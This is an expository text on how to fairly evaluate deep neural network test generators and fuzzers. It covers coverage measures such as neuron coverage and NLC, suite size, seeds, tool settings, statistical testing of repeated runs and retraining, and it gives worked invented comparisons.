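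### Controlling for the size of the suite

Earlier studies found that adding inputs from an attack to a test suite raises its coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that adding any inputs can have this effect. They demonstrate this with a finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's output range on the training data into k sections and measures the share of sections that the suite reaches.

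A suite of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images covered 58.53% of the sections in a ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 attacked images raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%. The network classifies about 91% of ordinary test images correctly, so few of the added ordinary images would have failed, yet they raised coverage more than the attacked images did.

To remove the effect of suite size, Chen and colleagues built suites with equal numbers of inputs but different shares of attacked inputs. They used nine pairs of network and dataset, including driving and speech, and built 500 suites for each attack and size. In suites of 1,000 inputs, the rank correlation between neuron coverage and the share of attacked inputs ranged from −0.86 to 0.34 and was negative in 17 of 29 cases. They reached the same overall conclusion for the share of inputs that actually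 failed.

Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better. It rates each input by how unusual the resulting neuron activity is compared with the training data, divides the range of ratings into sections and measures the share of sections that the suite reaches. Its correlation with the share of attacked inputs was at least moderate for five of the nine pairs. However, the result depends heavily on where the tester ends the range. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, moving the upper end from the highest rating to one that a tenth of the inputs exceeded lowered one correlation from 0.91 to 0.08. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the same change lowered a correlation from 0.71 to −0.86.

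Suite size matters a great deal when comparing tools. In the invented example, Tool A generated ten times as many inputs as Tool B, so it might well reach higher coverage even if its inputs were less varied.

### Coverage and fault clusters

Coverage could still be useful if it tracked the number of distinct faults rather than failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tested this on ordinary images, using the same random samples as for geometric diversity, in five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. The table gives the range of rank correlations between coverage and the number of fault clusters in a sample.

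| Network and dataset | Neuron coverage | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | −0.22 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.07 to 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | −0.06 to 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

The 20 correlations for neuron coverage averaged 0.09, compared with 0.31 for geometric diversity. Only two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. With 60 samples of each size, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.25 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship, though one that weak would be of little use for ranking tools.

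Geometric diversity and the clusters share image features, which could exaggerate the gap between geometric diversity and neuron coverage. But the overlap doesn't explain why neuron coverage did so poorly.

### Neural coverage

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* accepts much of this criticism and proposes a different measure, neural coverage (NLC). NLC drops the threshold and considers all the neurons in a layer together. The paper lists eight requirements for a good coverage measure. For example, the measure should use the exact outputs of neurons, reflect how they vary together and have no settings to tune. According to the paper, only NLC meets all eight.

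NLC uses variance, which measures how widely one neuron's outputs spread over the suite, and covariance, which measures how far two neurons rise and fall together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (sum of the absolute covariances over all ordered pairs of neurons) / m².

The sum includes each neuron paired with itself, which gives that neuron's variance. If two neurons have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1, the layer's NLC is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75. The network's NLC is the sum over its layers.

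One experiment tested whether the measures distinguish new images from near-copies. The researchers made thousands of copies of 100 CIFAR-10 test images with faint random noise. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage achieved by the training images on a ResNet-50, with a neuron coverage threshold of 0.75.

| Suite | Neuron coverage added | NLC added |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images | 2.15 points | 1.03 |
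| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 points | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 points | 0.47 |

Neuron coverage is higher for the near-copies than for the real test set, so such copies can inflate it just as they inflate a count of failures. NLC is higher for the real test set, as most people would expect.

Kim and colleagues dispute this order. They argue that noisy copies may produce varied activity in the network even if they look alike to people. When they chose the 100 images to be as representative as possible, the noisy copies kept most of the full test set's variety, as measured by neuron activity. This is a reasonable objection to treating the order as certain, but it doesn't make noisy copies useful for finding different faults.

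They also question a second ranking, in which the ordinary test set should score higher than a set of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. They created 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with a deliberately introduced fault. The ordinary set exposed 44 of them and the attacked set exposed 46. The difference is small, and they seem to have attacked the whole test set, whereas the original experiment attacked only a tenth of it. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that attacked images are poor tests if the network classifies them correctly.

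### A score that can fall

Kim and colleagues' more serious objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, so the larger suite scores lower even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

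To avoid this, NLC updates its value only when a new input raises it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the rule discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 once +10 and −10 are added.

Kim and colleagues measured how input order affects NLC scores by shuffling whole test sets 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest score on CIFAR-10, and from 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. If two tools' NLC scores on ImageNet differ by less than about 10%, the order of the inputs alone could explain the difference.

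NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Its proposers reply that testers should raise it as far as they can, because nobody can eliminate all of a network's mistakes. NLC is also meant to describe all of a network's layers, but in every network Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

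The original neuron coverage has none of the first three defects. It never falls when the suite grows, does not depend on order and cannot exceed 100%. These properties make it a consistent score, but not necessarily a good predictor of failures or faults.

### Coverage as a guide and as a score

A tool can use coverage to guide its search, and a study can use it to score the result. Evidence that coverage works for one of these uses doesn't show that it works for the other. Kim and colleagues reject NLC as a score but agree that it can be useful for guiding a search.

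*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* compares measures for guiding fuzzing by running the same fuzzer with each. In each round, the fuzzer altered a seed up to 50 times and kept the first valid image that raised the chosen measure. It stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Guide | Pictures kept | Failing pictures | Share that fail |
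|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 | 87% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 | 59% |
| None | 10,000 | 4,730 | 47% |

This is good evidence that NLC is the better guide of the two, since both guided searches followed the same rules. The comparison with the unguided search is less clear because the searches differed in more than the guide. Without a guide, the fuzzer kept the first alteration in every round and didn't check whether it was valid. The guided searches could try up to 50 alterations per round but had to stay within limits on how much a picture could change.

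A coverage-guided tool may find many failures for reasons other than coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures reported in earlier work probably came from searching for inputs that fool the network, not from high coverage. Running the same tool with its coverage guidance switched off would show how much the guidance adds.

Judging a coverage-guided tool by coverage is circular. The tool keeps inputs because they raise coverage, so a high score shows only that the search worked as designed. Judging whether the design is good requires examining the failures the tool finds. Suppose Tool A follows neuron coverage and reaches 70%, while Tool B ignores it and reaches 50%. If Tool A's failures form three clusters and Tool B's form 25, Tool A scores higher even though Tool B found more varied failures. Scoring both tools with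 a different coverage measure doesn't fully solve the problem, because inputs chosen to produce unusual neuron activity are likely to raise several such measures.

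## Designing a fair comparison

Two studies can apply the same formula to the same tools and still produce different rankings, because the results also depend on each study's choice of seeds, budget, tool settings, network under test and number of runs.

### Budget and seeds

Suppose Tool A finds 500 valid failing inputs in one hour and Tool B finds 270. If each tool could generate only 1,000 inputs, at the same failure rate as before, Tool A would find 50 and Tool B would still find 270. A time limit suits a tester who pays for computing time, and an input limit suits one who pays for every call to the network. A study can report results under both limits if it logs when each failure appeared and how many inputs had been generated by then.

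Vekariya and colleagues gave each of their 84 fuzzing configurations 15,000 rounds and let the running time vary. Runs took an average of 128 minutes with the fastest coverage measure, which tracks how far an input's features lie from the centre of its class, and more than 52 hours with k-multisection neuron coverage. Under a common time limit, runs with the faster measure would have completed about 25 times as many rounds, although the extra rounds might have added little because coverage had levelled off by the end of the runs.

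The number of seeds also matters. TensorFuzz picks its next seed from the whole queue only one time in six, and otherwise from the newest inputs. In 15,000 rounds, it picks from the whole queue about 2,500 times. The four datasets supplied between roughly 7,400 and 24,000 seeds each, so TensorFuzz could not have reached most of them, which helps explain why it found failures for only 7% of them. With 100 seeds, it would probably have reached them all.

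Seeds can come from the training images or the test images. Training images may be harder to turn into failures because the network has already learned them, but using them leaves the test set untouched for later checks.

### Tool settings

In the DeepWalk study, Yuan and colleagues ran every tool with three guides: neuron coverage, NLC and TensorFuzz coverage, which counts clusters of similar neuron activity. The table gives the correctly formatted failing inputs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

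| Tool | Neuron coverage | NLC | TensorFuzz coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 19,679 | 65,387 | 3,209 |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 22,311 | 1,733 |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | 3,963 | 29,336 | 320 |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 4,979 | 96 |
| DeepTest | 614 | 4,001 | 1,199 |

DeepWalk's count varies by a factor of 20 and DeepSmartFuzzer's by more than 90. TensorFuzz does worst with the guide its own developers designed. DeepHunter has a higher count than DeepSmartFuzzer under neuron coverage and a lower one under NLC. DeepTest comes last in the first two columns and third in the last one.

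DeepWalk leads in every column and on the other nine networks, so the study's main result does not depend on the guide. But DeepSmartFuzzer guided by NLC found more failures than DeepWalk guided by neuron coverage, so a study that gave the two tools different guides could have reversed their order.

Mzoughi and colleagues averaged each tool's results over its configurations. Doing the same with the table above would give DeepHunter 10,500 failures and DeepSmartFuzzer 11,206, although DeepHunter finds more failures under two of the three guides. The NLC column determines which tool has the higher average because its numbers are by far the largest. An average also changes when a study adds or drops a configuration, and it doesn't show users how a tool performs in any particular configuration they might run.

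I think two other numbers are more useful. The result with default settings is what a new user will get, and the result with the best settings is what an experienced user can get. Researchers should choose the best settings on different seeds from those used in the final comparison. Otherwise, a tool with many settings gains an advantage, because some of its settings will do well on those seeds by luck.

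### The network under test

With neuron coverage as the guide, DeepWalk found 2.6 times as many failures as DeepHunter on the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, but only 2% more on MobileNet-V2 (2,591 to 2,531). With NLC, DeepSmartFuzzer beat DeepHunter on six of the ten networks and lost on four, so a study of a single network could have ranked either tool first.

Older tools often need changes before they can run on a newer network. To test EfficientNetB3, Mzoughi and colleagues rewrote the part of DeepHunter that records neuron activity, changed how it prepares images and made it skip layers that they considered uninformative. They also enlarged AdvGAN's generator. They describe the work as laborious because many tools are written for a single dataset. DeepHunter's weak results on ImageNet therefore apply to this modified version, and its developers might have made different changes. Reproducing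 a tool's published result on its original network before changing anything would at least rule out a faulty installation.

### Choosing rivals

A new tool can look good because the tools it is compared with were built for a different purpose. DELTA, developed by He and colleagues, looks for situations where an agent earns less reward than it could, but they compared it with three tools that look for crashes. All four used the same oracle and had two hours, and DELTA found 50.2% more bugs on average than the best of the other three on each task.

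DELTA's search favours starting positions where the second agent clearly outperforms the first. Without that preference, it found fewer bugs than the best rival on Acrobot (2,238 compared with 3,869) and Walker2D (1,009 compared with 1,150). Part of DELTA's lead therefore comes from searching for what the study counts, which the rivals did not do. A random search with the same oracle would have been a useful addition.

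Tools also combine several parts, and a comparison of whole tools cannot show which part made the difference. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges this about its own results. LATTE uses a newer kind of VAE than SinVAD does, and Mzoughi and colleagues suggest improving SinVAD by making the same change. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to choose a tool, but a researcher who wants to credit LATTE's search method would have to give both tools the same generative model.

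### Ten hazards

In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) checked 30 papers for ten weaknesses in their experiments. The papers were published in leading software engineering venues between 2018 and 2022, and every one had at least three of the weaknesses. In the table, data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated or cropped ones, and adversarial training means training on attacked images with their correct labels.

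| Hazard | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Networks already outdated at publication | 7 |
| Robustness tested only on non-robust networks | 22 |
| Networks trained without data augmentation, or no mention of it | 12 |
| Settings not optimised, or no mention of it | 12 |
| Unsuitable measures of effectiveness | 16 |
| Retrained network tested on the seeds of its new training data | 7 |
| No comparison with common methods of evaluating robustness or generalisation | 22 |
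| No check whether extra training alone explains the gain | 7 |
| No data augmentation during retraining | 6 |
| No comparison with adversarial training | 8 |

The low numbers for retraining are misleading, because only nine of the 30 papers retrained a network. Seven of those nine reused their seeds, and seven did not check the effect of extra training. The unsuitable measures include neuron coverage and the plain number of misclassified inputs. Some of the counts are inconsistent, because the study lists 21 papers as not targeting robustness and 22 as testing robustness only on non-robust networks, so at least 13 papers must be in both groups.

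Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own experiments on six CIFAR-10 networks, five of them trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, fooled the ordinary network on every image and the most robust network on only a third of them. Strong attacks all score close to 100% on ordinary networks, so researchers cannot tell these attacks apart by testing on such networks.

The first experiment split 1,000 images into 40 random groups and checked whether various test measures could identify the groups on which the network did worst. Whether they could depended on the network and the settings. One measure scored how surprising the neuron activity was. On attacked images, its correlation with accuracy was −0.96 for one robust network and 0.91 for another. For a third network, raising the neuron coverage threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 changed a correlation from −0.69 to 0.79.

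Later studies have addressed some of the hazards. LATTE's evaluation reports both the number of failures and how far the generated images drift from their seeds. But it still includes small networks for MNIST, a dataset that Ghamizi and colleagues consider irrelevant because networks already solve it. All ten of its networks also had standard training. Mzoughi and colleagues added a larger network and a visual distance, but did no retraining.

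### Repeated runs

Most tools make random choices, so a second run gives a different count. Ghamizi and colleagues doubt that repetition is worthwhile, because their own results varied by less than 1% over five runs. They may be right about the accuracy of retrained networks, but failure counts vary more. Over ten runs on LeNet-4, the standard deviation of the failure count was 4% of the mean for LATTE and 9% for SinVAD.

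Suppose two invented tools, P and Q, each run five times and find these numbers of valid failures:

- P: 210, 250, 260, 300 and 330, with a mean of 270
- Q: 190, 220, 240, 255 and 270, with a mean of 235

The Vargha–Delaney effect size, written Â, is the chance that a random run of P beats a random run of Q:

Â = (pairs of runs in which P is higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

P is higher in 18 of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so Â = 18/25 = 0.72. A value of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means P is higher in every pair, and 0 means Q is higher in every pair. Vargha and Delaney's usual thresholds are 0.56 for a small difference, 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 for a large one, so P's advantage counts as large.

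The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney U test, measures how easily chance could produce such a result. If the tools were equally good, all 252 ways of dividing the ten ranked results between them would be equally likely. In 78 of these, the result is at least as lopsided as 18 pairs to 7, so the p-value is 78/252 = 0.31. This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so these runs are not enough to conclude that P is better, even though the estimated difference is large. With five runs each, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if one tool wins at least 23 of the 25 pairs, and with three runs each, it cannot fall below 0.05 at all.

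Mzoughi and colleagues used both statistics on their ten groups of seeds. They report significant differences and "a large effect size (Â₁₂ > 0.5)" in most cases, but a value just above 0.5 means almost no difference. They cite Hess and Kromrey for their thresholds but don't list them. Papers that cite the same source usually give thresholds of 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 for Cliff's delta, which equals 2Â₁₂ − 1. These correspond to Â₁₂ values of about 0.57, 0.67 and 0.74, slightly stricter than the usual thresholds for Â₁₂.

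Every tool in that study ran on the same ten groups, so the paired version of the test, the signed-rank test, would suit the data better. It compares the tools within each group, which removes the effect of some groups being harder than others. The paper does not specify which version it used.

He and colleagues also report significant differences after five runs. On Acrobot, however, DELTA averaged 5,450 bugs (margin of error 1,242) and the best rival averaged 3,869 (margin of error 1,425). A t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.05, so this lead is less certain than the others.

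A statistically significant result applies only to the factors that varied between runs. The ten groups in the study by Mzoughi and colleagues contain different seeds, but each dataset has only one trained network, so the statistical tests cannot show that the ranking would hold for another trained copy of that network. Researchers also cannot treat 10,000 generated inputs as 10,000 repetitions, because inputs from the same seed resemble each other. With so many inputs, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

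### Retraining as an outside yardstick

Guo and colleagues list network improvement as one of seven aspects on which studies judge generators. Ghamizi and colleagues go further and argue that a testing method's value lies in how much its results improve the network. Measuring improvement after retraining has an advantage over the other measures, because near-copies add little to the training data and pictures with wrong labels make the network worse.

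Yuan and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on the failures each tool found. Because DeepWalk found many more failures than the other tools, they also retrained on a random sample of its failures, about as many as DeepHunter found in total.

| Failures used for retraining | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 76.15% | 93.77% |
| DeepWalk, all | 83.28% | 94.07% |
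| DeepWalk, sample of 7,000 or 2,000 | 80.75% | 93.96% |
| DeepHunter, all (7,455 or 2,011) | 78.86% | 93.86% |
| TensorFuzz, all | 78.32% | 93.83% |
| DeepSmartFuzzer, all | 72.90% | 93.73% |
| DeepTest, all | 72.16% | 93.24% |

On ImageNet, DeepWalk's accuracy lead over DeepHunter shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.9 when the samples are of similar size, so more than half of the lead came from having more failures. On CIFAR-10, with samples of equal size, the lead is 0.1 points, or ten of the 10,000 test images. DeepSmartFuzzer found five times as many failures as TensorFuzz, but retraining on them lowered accuracy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to altered pictures that no longer match their labels.

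The study took its seeds from the training images and measured accuracy on the test images, which avoided one of the hazards. Retraining on TensorFuzz's 783 failures raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points, almost as much as retraining on DeepHunter's 7,455. But extra training could account for much of both gains, because the study did not retrain a network for equally long without the new failures.

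Experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues show how much extra training alone can improve accuracy. They trained an ordinary network for 40 more passes through the data, with part of the training set replaced by images chosen for their neuron coverage. Accuracy on blurred, rotated and otherwise corrupted images rose from 57.5% to 62.9%. A comparison network given the same amount of extra training on the ordinary data reached 70.4%, so the smaller gain is not evidence that choosing images for neuron coverage helped.

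In these experiments, extra training or standard data augmentation gave the best accuracy on ordinary images, and augmentation or simple attacks usually did best on corrupted ones. Plain adversarial training improved robustness the most in all but two cases, where images chosen by a test measure gave slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the paper, however, plain adversarial training was always best for robustness.

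Testing a retrained network on its seed images also exaggerates the gain. After adversarial training guided by neuron coverage, one network correctly classified 88.0% of new images but 95.2% of the images that had served as seeds. Under attack, the figures were 50.4% and 62.7%. Vekariya and colleagues used test images as seeds, so their network had already trained on altered copies of many of those images when they checked whether retraining had harmed its accuracy on the original test set. The true loss in accuracy may be larger than the 0.37 points they report.

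He and colleagues handled this better. They retrained each agent on runs in which the second agent had done better, then tested it both on the crashes they already knew about and with a new two-hour search for crashes.

| Task | Crashes before retraining | Known crashes that remained | Crashes in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
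| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

On Walker2D, retraining seemed to remove 98% of the crashes, but the new search found only 58% fewer crashes than before. The 58% figure is the better estimate of the improvement, though it still includes any benefit of further training in general, because the study had no agent retrained on other data.

Even a careful retraining experiment measures only how useful failures are for one kind of repair. A tester deciding whether a network is safe to use needs to know its weaknesses, whether or not retraining can remove them.

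### When no tool wins on every measure

The table lists the best tool on each measure in the study by Mzoughi and colleagues, leaving out SinVAD's unusable ImageNet pictures.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per seed | AdvGAN | DeepFault | DeepFault |
| Failure rate per input | AdvGAN | DeepFault | DeepFault |
| Visual closeness to the seed (LPIPS) | AdvGAN | DeepHunter | DeepHunter |
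| Variation in the size of alterations | SinVAD | SinVAD | DeepHunter |
| Time per image | DeepFault | DeepFault | AdvGAN |

One tool dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A tester can then discard the dominated tool without deciding which measures matter most. When all five measures are included, no tool in this study dominates another on any dataset. But the variation in alteration size is a poor measure of diversity, and without it AdvGAN dominates SinVAD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each added measure makes dominance rarer, so it is better to use a few that assess different qualities.

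Ghamizi and colleagues recommend the same approach for retrained networks, because one kind of accuracy can rise while another falls. After ordinary extra training, one robust network was 95.0% accurate on normal images but only 6.6% accurate under attack. When it was retrained with images chosen for neuron coverage instead, it was 89.8% accurate on normal images and 57.2% accurate under attack.

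Many comparisons avoid this situation by combining the measures into one score, which requires a weight for each measure. Suppose Tool A finds 500 valid failures and 3 clusters, and Tool B finds 270 valid failures and 25 clusters. If each number is divided by the best result, Tool A gets 1 for valid failures and 0.12 for clusters, and Tool B gets 0.54 and 1. Tool B has the higher total if valid failures count for less than 66% of the score, and Tool A does if they count for more. The choice of weight depends on what the tester wants, so no measurement can determine it.

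Adding a third tool to the comparison can also reverse the order of two others, even though their own results have not changed. With a weight of 75% on valid failures, Tool A's total is 0.78 and Tool B's is 0.66. If a third tool finds 2,000 valid failures in a single cluster, the best result for valid failures becomes 2,000, and the totals fall to 0.22 for Tool A and 0.35 for Tool B.

### A reporting table for Tools A and B

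The table shows the full invented comparison. It assumes that each tool ran ten times with default settings on the same classifier, with 100 new seeds per run. It also assumes that the averages match the numbers used so far and that all valid inputs keep their labels. The ranges and retraining results are new.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time, training time | 1 hour, none | 1 hour, 2 hours | A |
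| Inputs generated | 10,000 | 1,000 | |
| Failing inputs | 2,000 | 300 | |
| Valid failing inputs (range over runs) | 500 (380–610) | 270 (235–300) | A |
| Valid failures per generated input | 5% | 27% | B |
| Failure rate per seed (range over runs) | 20% (14–27%) | 60% (51–68%) | B |
| Machine time per valid failure, with training | 7.2 s | 40 s | A |
| The same with a ten-second check of each failing input | 47 s | 51 s | A |
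| Covered classes in samples of 300 failures | 2 | 10 | B |
| Failure evenness | 0.14 | 1 | B |
| Clusters, with both tools' failures pooled | 3 | 25 | B |
| Accuracy gained by retraining on 200 valid failures, beyond the gain from equal extra training | 0.1 points | 0.6 points | B |

Two rows have no winner because generating more inputs is not a merit in itself, and the raw number of failing inputs includes invalid ones. Â is 1 in Tool A's favour for valid failures, since the ranges do not overlap, and 1 in Tool B's favour for the rate per seed. More runs would not settle the choice, because neither tool is better on every measure. Tool A is the better choice for someone who needs as many valid failures as possible in one hour. Tool B is the better choice for someone who wants to find different weaknesses or retrain on a small set of failures, and its training time will matter less with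 each additional network they test.
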